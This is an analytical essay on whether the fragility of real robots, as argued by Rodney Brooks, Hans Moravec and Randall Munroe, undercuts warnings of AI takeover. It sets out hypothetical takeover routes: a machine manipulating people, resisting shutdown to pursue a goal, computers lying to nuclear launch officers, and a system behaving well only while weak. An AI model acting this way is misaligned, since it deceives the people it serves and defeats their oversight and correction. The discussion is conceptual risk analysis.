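# Roboticists' experience of fragile machines as grounds for dismissing AI takeover

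## Robots and the public argument over AI risk in 2014

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The idea is old in fiction, but in 2014 a philosopher's book and remarks by famous people brought it into the newspapers as a serious prospect. Several roboticists thought the worry absurd. They worked every day with machines that fell over, got stuck and could not handle simple objects, and they did not see how such machines could threaten anyone. Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, gave the best-known statement of this view that November in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014).

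Whether the poor performance of real robots shows that an AI takeover is implausible depends on what goes wrong when robots fail and on what the people warning about AI had claimed.

### Robots, autonomy and two meanings of "AI"

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and acts. Its sensors may include cameras, microphones, touch switches and instruments that time echoes. A controller, normally a computer, turns the sensor readings into commands for the actuators, which are the parts that act on the physical world, such as motors, grippers and valves. A humanoid is a robot with a roughly human form, usually with two arms and often two legs, though most working robots look nothing like a person.

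On Robohub, Brooks described a simple case, the Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot from his earlier company iRobot. It slows down when it senses an obstacle and then heads away from it, and it has triply redundant methods of detecting a step or a stair. When acoustic sensors in its suction system pick up the noise of dirt in the air flow, the Roomba stops exploring and circles the spot until the noise drops below a preset level.

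Failures can start anywhere in this loop. A robot that drops a cup may have misjudged where the cup was, chosen a bad grip, or had fingers too weak to hold it, and only some of those are shortcomings of intelligence. Weight and power also cause problems, which the roboticist Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University described in *The Universal Robot* in 1991. Mobile robots built for human-sized spaces weighed many hundreds of pounds, and about a third of that was the lead-acid batteries needed to run one for a day. Legs used so much power that he expected the first general-purpose robots to roll on wheels. Dexterity, meaning skill in grasping and manipulating varied objects, existed in the laboratory, where a three-fingered hand at MIT could hold and orient bolts and eggs, though slowly.

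Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing it moment by moment. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance. A Roomba running on its weekly schedule is autonomous, although somebody has to empty its bin. Brooks thought the Roomba was perhaps the most self-directed robot in the world at the time, because most others either worked in completely repetitive surroundings or had an operator choosing their actions second by second. The same robot can be autonomous or teleoperated, so a film of one doing something deft is poor evidence of autonomy unless the viewer knows whether a person was controlling it.

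"AI" is a less precise word than "robot". Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) listed examples then in use, including programs that play chess, rank search results, transcribe speech and manage inventories. Many of them beat people at their one task and could do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and in 2014 nobody had built a usable one. In *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published in January 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make such systems safe, attributed part of the quarrel to researchers usually using "AI" to mean a set of present techniques, while the people giving warnings meant AGI. Researchers who understood the word that way would naturally be puzzled by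 calls to keep watch on "AI".

The surveys of the period used another term, "high-level machine intelligence", for AI that matches or beats an ordinary worker in most professions. Since professions include plumbing and nursing, a forecast of high-level machine intelligence seems to cover a good deal of physical skill, which a forecast about intellectual work does not.

### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists called the gap between clever programs and clumsy machines Moravec's paradox. Tasks that are hard for people, such as calculation, are often easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard for them. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying two ten-digit numbers, which most people cannot do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which anyone can do. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match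 people at finding the cats until the 2010s.

The usual source is Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring a computer to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, and difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". The book also describes a robot programmed to fetch a cup. If the robot finds the door closed and cannot open it, it stands there repeating "knock knock" until someone lets it in. He wrote that many robots of the day behaved like this, and compared them to a wasp that drags a paralysed caterpillar to its burrow. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar slightly while the wasp is busy at the entrance, the wasp fetches it back and repeats the motions of opening the burrow, apparently for as long as the experimenter keeps moving it. He proposed giving the robot a module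 that would detect repetition and produce a mild pain signal each time, so that the machine could in effect get bored.

In his 1991 essay, Moravec traced the observation to disappointing early results in robotics. By 1965, computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to such machines. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, but the robots, even with the best control software then available, took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. The gap remained two decades later. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top hundred chess players, but someone had to type in the moves, and a machine to find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

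Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people are not very good at it in absolute terms, but they had nothing better to compare themselves with until computers arrived.

Moravec also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the human retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, and estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to keep up with one retina. Extrapolating to the whole brain gave ten trillion. He put the average computer of 1991 at a million times better than people at arithmetic, about level in very narrow areas of reasoning such as chess,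 and a million times worse at perception and controlling movement. Machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. At that rate, a millionfold gap closes in forty years, which fits his forecast that hardware would match even the well-developed parts of human intelligence in less than fifty. The extrapolation is the weak point because it uses one well-understood circuit in the eye to represent the entire brain, and Moravec himself treated the software as a separate problem.

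The paradox's author was describing the order in which abilities would arrive, and he set no limit on them. In the same essay, he predicted that robots would be able to replace people in every essential task some time after 2050.

Researchers now dispute whether Moravec's paradox can predict anything. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested it. A test would plot how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people against how hard each is for machines. Narayanan argued that researchers instead look at the tasks that interest them. They ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the tasks left, difficulty for people and difficulty for machines are bound to look inversely related. Narayanan also pointed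 to computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples) sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec wrote his book. Narayanan thought robotics could see a similar jump, and he called the expectation that it will not "false comfort".

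This is a good objection to using the paradox as a forecasting rule, but it does not change the historical record available to roboticists in 2014. Over the previous forty years, programs had steadily improved at board games while robots still struggled with blocks and doors.

### The warnings of 2014

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *The Independent*, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They used a new Johnny Depp film to introduce their warning that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, nobody would reply that we would leave the lights on, but the world was treating AI more or less that way. They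 imagined machines that outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons people cannot understand. The list does not include robots that can walk or grasp, though the article mentions autonomous weapons as a nearer concern.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain in July and in the United States in September (Chen 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, was the founding director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied risks to humanity's long-term survival. On August 2 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Developments in the industry also gave people reason to take such warnings seriously. An August interview with Bostrom, Noema's *AI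 Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, noted that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind that year and set up a safety and ethics board, and that Facebook had opened its own AI laboratory.

Musk made his most quoted remark on October 24, when an audience member at an MIT aeronautics conference asked him about AI: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." In the fuller exchange, reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he introduced the phrase "biggest existential threat" with "If I were to guess", a qualifier the headlines omitted, and asked for some regulatory oversight. He also said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind.

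On December 2, Hawking responded to a reporter's question about the new software that helped him speak by warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He expected such a system to redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, too fast for slowly evolving humans to compete. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less worried and believed people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time".

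Much of the coverage turned these warnings into stories about robots. The BBC used the subheading "Rise of the robots" in its report. Hawking had spoken of artificial intelligence, but City A.M. wrote in *Stephen Hawking* that a "robot revolution" could end humanity. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported the MIT remarks and linked below them to a piece about Musk's fear of a "Terminator"-like catastrophe. Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, tried to steer away from robots in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He explained that the concern was about how a capable system would pursue its goals, but the photograph with the article showed a humanoid robot's hand working a switchboard at a trade fair in Hanover. Yet the villain in several films of this kind is a computer. Brooks named *2001*, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* and *I, Robot*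 in his post, and observed that in all of them a computer decides that people cannot be trusted to run things.

Some of the dispute took place on the website Edge, where *The Myth Of AI*, by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), started a discussion that included Brooks and Russell. Lanier thought that talk of superintelligence had become a kind of religion. He asked readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He argued that it would make little difference whether terrorists or an algorithm sent them, because "the part that causes the problem is the actuator". MIRI thought the discussion had become about people's associations with the word "AI", and that hardly anyone had examined what Bostrom had written.

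### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom argues that machines may one day greatly exceed humans in general intelligence, though nobody knows when. Such a machine's intelligence would not determine its goals, and almost any final goal would give it reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. If it were capable enough to get its way, a plausible default outcome would be human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He concludes that people need to work out how to give such a machine a goal that is good for them before anyone builds the first one.

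Bostrom's usual example is a superintelligent agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they could turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because it could use the atoms in their bodies. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom compared humans facing such a machine to chimpanzees, who cannot negotiate with humans.

The thesis includes no prediction that any of this will happen soon. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median estimates were a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought these figures gave too little probability to later dates. Muehlhauser reported that the same researchers gave an average probability of 8% to "existential catastrophe" and 40% to an outcome that was good on balance.

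*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, includes one premise about physical power, that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. A reader who knows how badly robots grip and walk may well ask where the physical means would come from. In September 2014, two months before Brooks's post, an interviewer asked Bostrom whether we should stop building robots. Bostrom answered that his book's worry was not specifically about robots. "It is not in the body that the danger lies," he said, but in the mind a future machine might have. A superintelligence that began with no direct means of affecting the physical world might manipulate people into doing its bidding, or into giving it what it needed to build its own technology.

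## Rodney Brooks's case that AI is a tool and not a threat

Brooks was one of the most successful roboticists. When he came to the United States from Australia in 1977, there were, by his count, three mobile robots in the world. Moravec ran experiments with the one at Stanford, which took six hours to move 60 feet. Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, noticed that insects with a hundred thousand neurons outperformed every existing robot, and took insect intelligence as his model. He told this story to the futurist Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers.

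Brooks founded iRobot in 1990 with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. After 14 failed business models, the company found two that worked, both in 2002. One was selling robots to the military. Soldiers sent them into caves in Afghanistan and later used about 6,500 of them to deal with roadside bombs. The best-known model was the PackBot, a small tracked vehicle with an arm, driven remotely by an operator. The other business was the Roomba, and iRobot had shipped more than 20 million by 2018. Brooks's next company, Rethink Robotics, sold Baxter, a two-armed factory robot that can work beside people without a safety cage and learns a job when someone demonstrates it.

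None of these machines is very clever. Brooks told Ford that people would dismiss the AI in the military robots as "almost nothing", although the robots had worked in war zones for years. He contrasted them with the impressive machines in publicity videos, which usually have a team of engineers off camera. So his doubts about an AI takeover came from long experience of robots that sold in large numbers and mostly did their jobs.

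### The post of November 2014

Brooks published his post on Rethink's website on Monday, November 10, and Robohub republished it the next day. He was responding to people in technology "but not AI" who had warned of malevolent machines. He told everyone to relax and wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. In his view, people had seen real progress in one part of AI but had not grasped how much harder it would be to build "sentient volitional intelligence". By "volitional" he meant that a machine would have its own intentions and goals.

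Brooks began with deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress. It lets people teach a machine to sort inputs into classes and to fit curves to data over time. A trained system can tell whether a picture shows a cat, or what is about to fail in a jet engine as a sensor heats up. In his view, it does not learn what a cat is, or that cats and dogs are much more like each other than either is like a salamander. It cannot explain how it reached an answer, when the answer applies or what would follow if the answer were false. The training also doesn't give it any "intent" or overarching goals. A malevolent AI would need all of this, because being evil towards people requires both intention and an understanding of what people want.

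Brooks took his next examples from his own products. A Roomba about to run into a person treats the person like any other obstacle, whereas dogs and even sheep recognise humans as a special category and have some expectations about them. The Roomba has no information that people have anything to do with the dirt, or that houses exist. Baxter has a little more common sense. If it drops a part on the way to a box, it gives up the motion because it has nothing left to deliver. If its arm hits somebody, it stops and backs off. But it has no way of connecting the person it has just hit with the person who trains it, because its software puts them in separate categories.

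Brooks said that nobody was really trying to fix this by giving the robot the general knowledge of a system like Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because the difficulties were enormous and poorly understood. Researchers call the underlying difficulty the symbol grounding problem. A program may store the sentence "cups hold liquid" without linking the word "cup" to the thing in front of its camera. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades writing down millions of logical sentences about the world, and a website called Open Mind Common Sense had collected more from volunteers. Other researchers found both collections useful, but neither had given a machine even a simple understanding of the world.

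Brooks did not expect faster computers to help much. People had been flying winged aircraft for over a century, yet only recently had Russ Tedrake at MIT and others got one to land on a branch as birds do. Faster chips gave the researchers better software tools, but mathematics made the landing possible, in particular the equations for a stalling wing. Brooks also questioned whether brains and computers are the same sort of thing. He wanted to see a simulated worm brain produce all of a worm's behaviour before he would believe in a simulated human brain. Three years later he reported that researchers had known the wiring of one worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, but that a project to simulate the animal was not yet halfway done.

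Then he listed what a successful malevolent AI would need:

- "a direct understanding of the world";
- "dexterous hands and/or other tools" that could "out manipulate people";
- an understanding of humans deep enough to outwit them.

Each of these, he wrote, called for much harder innovations than landing on a branch, and would take thousands of scientists and engineers "most likely, centuries". If we were "spectacularly lucky", the next 30 years would bring AI "with the intentionality of a lizard", and robots using it would be useful tools. In the same post he called the time scale "a completely open question", which is hard to reconcile with "centuries", and cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of how inaccurate past predictions had been.

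### An argument about missing abilities

Brooks argues in the post that robots achieve little even when they work as intended. People often remember it as an argument that robots are too unreliable to conquer anyone, but no robot in the post breaks down. The Roomba avoids the stairs and Baxter detects when it has dropped something, as their designers intended. Brooks mentions hands as a requirement only once, in the list of three conditions. Even the aircraft that could not perch had good enough wings but lacked the necessary equations.

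Early readers took it the same way. The technology site Motherboard summed up the case as "we're nowhere close to creating an intelligent machine", and gave two requirements for a dangerous robot: it would have to recognise us as human and want to destroy us. The summary did not mention hands. The article itself warned that Baxter would put poor people out of work. A trade site, The Robot Report, later reprinted a long extract that stopped before the three conditions. It added a remark from a video in which Brooks said that AI systems lacked even the intentionality of an insect, and that he wished they had it.

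The difference between an unreliable machine and one that lacks an ability affects what evidence would count against Brooks. Engineers can usually make an unreliable machine more reliable with better parts and more testing, but nobody would think a takeover more likely because Roombas got stuck less often. A missing ability may depend on a discovery that nobody can schedule. If programs acquired lasting goals and a good understanding of people, Brooks's case would be much weaker, even if robots were still unreliable.

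### Are the three conditions necessary?

The time scale depends on a takeover requiring all three abilities. If it does, it cannot happen before the slowest of them arrives, so a single ability that takes centuries would delay it for centuries. If a machine could take over without one of the three, that ability has no bearing on the date.

The condition about hands is the easiest to doubt. Taken narrowly, it requires machines that handle physical objects better than people do. Of the three films Brooks mentioned, only *I, Robot* fits, because its computer seizes power using humanoid robots. HAL's main advantage is that it runs the ship, and Colossus controls nuclear missiles and makes people do the rest. The films are not evidence of what is possible, but Brooks chose them as his examples of malevolent AI. Human dictators have not needed better manual skills than the people they ruled either.

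But he did write "and/or other tools". If a tool can be anything that gets physical results, including a weapons system or money to pay workmen, the condition becomes quite plausible. It also stops being about robots, so nobody could use the slow progress of robot hands to estimate when a machine will meet it.

A takeover would probably need some understanding of people, at least once people notice and resist. How deep that understanding has to be depends on how well organised the resistance is. Brooks seems to have used "direct" understanding to mean the kind that comes from sensing and acting, as opposed to reading sentences that somebody typed in. The dispute was over whether sentences could ever be enough, and the failure of Cyc shows only that one way of using them had not worked.

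The conditions are not independent either. A machine that fully met the first and third could persuade people to supply the second. Bostrom had said roughly this to an interviewer two months earlier.

Intent is a further premise. The three conditions in Brooks's sentence are what a "volitional AI" would need to succeed, so the machine must already have volition. A machine without intent won't try to take over, and one with intent but no hands will try and fail. Baxter has arms but no intent, while HAL has intent but can act only through the ship. One can accept either premise and reject the other, as Lanier did that same week when he argued that it hardly matters who or what sends a killer drone.

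If Brooks was right about intent, he did not need the point about hands, because a machine with no wants will not turn on anyone, however dexterous it is. Hands matter only if intent turns out to be easy to build or unnecessary. MIRI argued in January 2015 that it was unnecessary, objecting that the danger Bostrom described did not require a machine to be cruel or hateful. Brooks's claim about intent does little to answer that objection, so he would have to rely on the three conditions.

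The meaning of "volition" also shifts somewhat. Brooks ranked the Roomba high because it comes out on a schedule and finds its own way around the furniture. Volition in this sense means acting on one's own choices over time. It comes in degrees, and customers will pay for it in a robot. A lizard has more of it than a Roomba, and neither bears anyone ill will. A machine could acquire a lot of it without anyone trying to build a malevolent machine.

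### Performance and competence

The website Edge asked its contributors for 2015, "What do you think about machines that think?" Brooks (2015) replied in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* that people keep confusing performance, which is success at a particular task, with competence, which is the broader ability we expect of a person who succeeds at it. In a later essay, he gave the example of a stranger in a foreign city who gives us sensible directions. We assume, usually correctly, that the same person can tell us how to pay for the bus, but this kind of inference goes wrong with machines.

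Brooks's simplest case was chess, where programs running on laptops had higher rankings than any human had ever achieved. But a program could not explain why a move was good, except that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options, and it could not teach anybody except as a sparring partner. It had no concept of a game. Brooks wrote that making it stronger "gets us no closer to competence in chess".

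He then considered an algorithm that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. It could estimate the probability that each pixel belonged to a baby, but it had no model of how a baby's parts fit together. It might therefore label a grotesque collage of baby parts "baby", while a person would immediately see what the picture was. It would also be useless to a robot that had to pick the baby up, feed it or change its diaper. Brooks concluded that fears of AI systems "conquering humans or making them irrelevant" had almost no basis. He compared them to expecting warp drive after seeing a more efficient car engine.

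This is good advice for anyone watching a demonstration, but it doesn't answer Bostrom. He asked what a generally capable machine would do if somebody built one, without saying when that would happen. He did not infer a general mind from a photo caption. The chess example is also a problem for Brooks, because the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 did not know it was playing chess. If a machine can win at chess without understanding it, Brooks needed another reason to think that lack of understanding would stop a machine from winning at something more important.

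Brooks argued in 2017 that a good human chess player can adapt to a small change in the rules, while a program like Deep Blue could not. He reasoned that the rules change all the time in the real world, so narrow skill would not get a machine far. This is a strong argument against narrow systems, but the people warning about AI takeover were talking about general ones.

In the Edge essay, Brooks also admits that image labelling had become much better than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier. He adds that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the thirty-year-old learning algorithm underneath deep learning, had no future: "They were wrong." Brooks took this history as a sign of how hard research is to schedule. It is much stronger evidence that nobody knows the timeline than that progress will take centuries.

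### The "Seven Deadly Sins" and machines with other values

Brooks (2017) discussed the subject most fully that September in his essay "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI". He had earlier treated every warning as a fear of malevolence, but he now distinguished four predictions: that people will build AGI; that AI will then improve itself without limit, known as the Singularity; that machines will become superhumanly good at getting things done without sharing human values; and that machines will come to hate people and destroy them.

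Brooks was less dismissive of the possibility of AGI than his reputation suggests. He wrote that "of course" it was possible in principle, and that he would never have gone into the field if he had thought otherwise. But he thought humans might not be smart enough to build it, and that it was much further off than most pundits believed. He also admitted that he should perhaps be wary of Arthur C. Clarke's rule that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong.

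The prediction about values is closest to Bostrom's. Brooks quoted an unnamed proponent who had imagined a machine inventing incredible technologies to turn all available matter into paperclips. Brooks replied that no such program could exist in the real world, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that people had given it would understand the problems it was causing them.

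Even if a machine understood that its actions hurt people, it may have no reason to stop. Swindlers know they are hurting their victims and do it anyway. Bostrom argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, and Brooks did not address this point. His answer is better as a prediction about engineering. People build such machines gradually, and a machine that kept misreading its owners' wishes would be a bad product long before it became powerful. As a small example, Brooks noted that after you buy an airline ticket, every web page shows you advertisements for flights to the same city for days. He blamed a badly designed evaluation function.

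Under the heading "Hollywood scenarios", Brooks argued that superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had plenty of lesser machines and long experience of them. Film-makers, he said, like to change one thing and leave the rest of the world alone, so that in *Blade Runner* a detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a pay phone. Brooks expected merely annoying machines to come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then "somewhat less intelligent and belligerent machines", all before any evil superintelligence, with people adjusting along the way.

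This is probably the best argument in the essay, since it explains how people would catch the problem in time. It assumes that early machines will misbehave in ways people can see, and that people will respond by fixing the cause. If a machine behaved well while it was weak because it had no opportunity to do anything else, the grumpy stage might never come.

Brooks dismissed researchers who wanted mathematical proof that an AI system's goals match those of humans. He wrote that large teams working for years could not prove a 1,000-line program safe from hackers, so they were unlikely to manage it for a large AI system. He added that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which have desires of their own and superhuman strength, and "we had not a single theorem about horses". But people manage horses by outsmarting them, and Bostrom was asking about machines that are smarter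 than people.

He also complained that he could not argue with claims about a technology so advanced that nobody knows its limits. If you handed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he might expect it to work forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. When people told Brooks that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, he answered, "That is not an argument." His complaint is fair against anyone who credits a future machine with unlimited power, but a takeover would require only more power than people could muster against it.

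One reader objected in the comments that similar reasoning could dismiss global warming, since the global climate had never changed rapidly in human history. Brooks replied that there was data for global warming and no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. This is puzzling, because he thought human-level machines were obviously possible in principle. His reply would make human ability the limit, and chess programs had already passed that limit in one field. Much of the disagreement is over what should count as evidence about a machine nobody has built. Brooks wanted data, while Bostrom argued from what such a machine would have reason to do.

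### The slowness of hardware

The seventh "sin" was to overestimate how quickly new technology is adopted, and here Brooks did argue from hardware. Web companies can change their software every hour because another copy costs almost nothing. Physical equipment costs money, so its owners keep it. The US Air Force was still flying a B-52 version introduced in 1961 and expected to keep flying it until at least 2040. Its nuclear missile launch system used eight-inch floppy disks. Brooks regularly saw factory computers running a 1990 version of Windows.

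Brooks's most telling example was factory control, because an AI making paperclips would presumably need factories. Most factories, including brand-new ones, run on programmable logic controllers, which were introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays. Technicians still program them as though they were a network of 24-volt relays. To change how information flows through a plant, consultants spend weeks working out what is there, and then tradespeople rewire it. One large equipment manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. On the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain these controllers. He called the idea of an AI system taking over the world's resources to make paperclips "a nutty fantasy", since there would be "people in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

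Brooks describes a practical obstacle: software cannot simply reorganise a factory, however clever it is. Even this is not a claim that machines break down, and the B-52 is on his list because it has lasted so well. His point counts against a fast takeover through industrial machinery, and it is much more concrete than anything in the 2014 post. It has less force against a slow takeover, or one in which people do the rewiring for pay.

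### Children, insects and a plastic grabber

In July 2018 Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* set out four goals that researchers would have to reach: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. These largely overlap with his three conditions but set a far lower standard. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, use chopsticks and safely pick up a cat, and Brooks wrote that no robot could do any of this in an unfamiliar place with objects it had not met before. An eight-year-old knows that someone who left the room before a toy was moved will look for it in the wrong box. Brooks wrote that reaching all four goals would be only "a small part of the way" to human-level intelligence.

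Brooks wrote that the "very first thing" the field needed was programs that could look after their own needs and "ensure their ongoing existence". AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, depended on some 200 engineers to find it processors, feed it the moves and restart it when necessary. Brooks called it "a super basket case". A Roomba that returns to its charger when its battery runs low is a small step in the right direction.

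Brooks treats a robot's ability to keep itself running as ordinary engineering, since a robot without it is a nuisance. Bostrom thinks a capable machine's interest in staying switched on is part of what makes it dangerous. Brooks also wrote that these programs might live "in the real world or in cyber space", and he left open whether they would need to be conscious. In his 2014 post, he had required a "sentient" machine with hands or other tools. Four years later, his description allowed that a program with no body and perhaps no awareness could count as an intelligent being with projects of its own.

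In his interview with Ford the same year, Brooks said he was not afraid of superintelligence arriving soon because "we don't have anything anywhere near as good as an insect". Insects learn from a handful of examples, cope with a changing world and have better mechanics than any robot. No machine came close to an insect's level of intent. AI programs, he said, had no memory of experience from one day to the next and no long-term goals, and each was "an idiot savant living in a sea of now". He guessed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2200.

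Ford asked whether the trouble with robot hands lay in the hardware or the software. "It's everything," Brooks answered, saying that the mechanics, skin, sensors and control all had to improve together. But his example points mainly to control. A person holding a plastic grabber toy, with a handle that squeezes a small claw shut, can do things with this "plastic junk" that no robot could match. If the hand were the main obstacle, bolting the toy to the end of a robot arm would give the same results. Brooks had also recently put together some IKEA furniture, which he reckoned took about 200 different dexterous tasks. He thought that with his own company's robots and a few months' work in a very restricted setting, his team might get a rough demonstration of one of them. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported that he called the idea of humanoid robots as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy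 thinking", partly because robots are so badly coordinated.

Brooks told Ford that security was "the big one" among the things people should worry about. He said American toll roads had replaced their toll collectors with a digital chain of electronic tags, cameras that read number plates, a website for registering the car and a bank that charges a card automatically. Other work was moving onto similar chains, which rested on "totally insecure components that can get hacked by anyone". He expected harm from governments, criminals and lone hackers, and thought it much less likely that a self-aware AI would do something wilful.

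A year earlier, Brooks had relied on old wiring and slow upgrades to keep a clever program away from the physical world. Now he was describing a growing part of that world that anyone with the right skills could break into from a keyboard, with no need for a robot's hands. On his account, an AI system would not do this because it has no goals of its own and understands too little, so by 2018 his case depended much more on these mental limits than on physical ones.

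## The argument that hostile robots would break down or get stuck

Brooks argued that machines lacked the understanding and the intent to take over. A simpler argument assumes that the robots are already hostile and predicts that they would fail anyway, because robots usually do. Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, stated it most clearly in 2012, two years before Brooks's post. In *Robot Apocalypse*, he responded to a reader who had asked how long humanity would last in a robot uprising. Munroe answered that the uprising would be short because the machines would soon break down or get stuck against a wall.

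### Munroe's robot apocalypse

Munroe said he was no expert, but he had more experience with robots than most people. He worked on robots at NASA in his first job after college, and his undergraduate project was on robot navigation. As a teenager he had entered student robotics contests, programmed software robots to fight in virtual tournaments and built underwater vehicles at home. He concluded from this experience that "robots never, ever work right."

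He then supposed that every existing machine had turned on us, and went through them by type. Laboratory robots would charge at the door, crash into it and fall over. Any that got through would have to cross the rubber threshold, and hours later people would find most of them in nearby bathrooms, attacking paper towel dispensers they had mistaken for humans. Phones could vibrate off kitchen tables and land on toes. Most cars would be parked, and cars would have no way to tell where they were going. They would also have far more trees and telephone poles to hit than people.

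Moving cars worried Munroe more. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year at an average of roughly 30 mph, which puts about ten million cars on the road at any moment, and everyone inside them would be in danger. But the drivers would still have a parking brake and a steering wheel with a direct mechanical link to the wheels. Factory arms are the biggest robots, but they are fixed in place, so people would only need to stay out of reach. A couple of firefighters could subdue a stray armed prototype. Military drones came closest to the Terminator, and Munroe thought them "pretty dangerous", but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in their hangars.

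Although the essay is about robots breaking down, it contains very few examples of breakdowns. The laboratory robots see and balance badly, the cars have no sensors to steer by, the factory arms cannot travel, and the drones need people to refuel and rearm them. These are separate problems, and engineers could solve one without solving the others. For example, a car with cameras and a map would avoid telephone poles even if laboratory robots still fell over at the door.

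Munroe acknowledged that technology was constantly improving, but he stipulated that his scenario would include no technological advances, only current machines reprogrammed "to blindly attack us". So the essay is about the machines of 2012, made hostile but no more intelligent, and acting without a plan. Bostrom and Hawking were worried about machines that did not exist yet and would be very good at planning.

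He also made an exception for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, but computers carry the messages and display the information at every level of the decision, and "the computers talking to all those people can lie". Only some people would ignore a false order to launch. This is the one attack in the essay that might destroy civilisation, and it doesn't require a robot to walk or grip anything, because people do the physical work.

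Munroe also gave a reason why machines might not use nuclear weapons against us. Machines that wanted to replace us would have to survive, and a nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics. Since people and computers tend to be in the same places, the machines could not hit us without hitting themselves. That might well deter them, but it has nothing to do with robots being clumsy. So on Munroe's account, clumsiness protects people from robots but does little to protect them from computers that can deceive the right people.

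### How often field robots failed

Munroe gave no failure rates, but researchers had been collecting them for a decade. In *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, Carlson and Murphy (2003) recorded the failures of 13 robots of seven models over two years. The robots worked for an average of 8 hours between failures and were fit to work less than 50% of the time. Among robots used in the field, the vehicle caused 42% of the failures and the control system 29%.

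Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004) added another year of data in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* and reported slightly better figures. The 15 robots had a mean time between failures of 24 hours and were available 54% of the time. The researchers warned that the times between failures varied too widely to predict the next failure from the averages.

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles in military and search-and-rescue work. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, and one set of trials had 35 failures in 32 days. The main source of failure differed between studies, so a manufacturer could not have solved the problem by replacing a single weak part. In one study, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that act on the surroundings, while in another, 54% were in the control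 system. Robots also failed because designers had built them for a narrow range of conditions, or because the radio link had too little range or was too slow to carry video.

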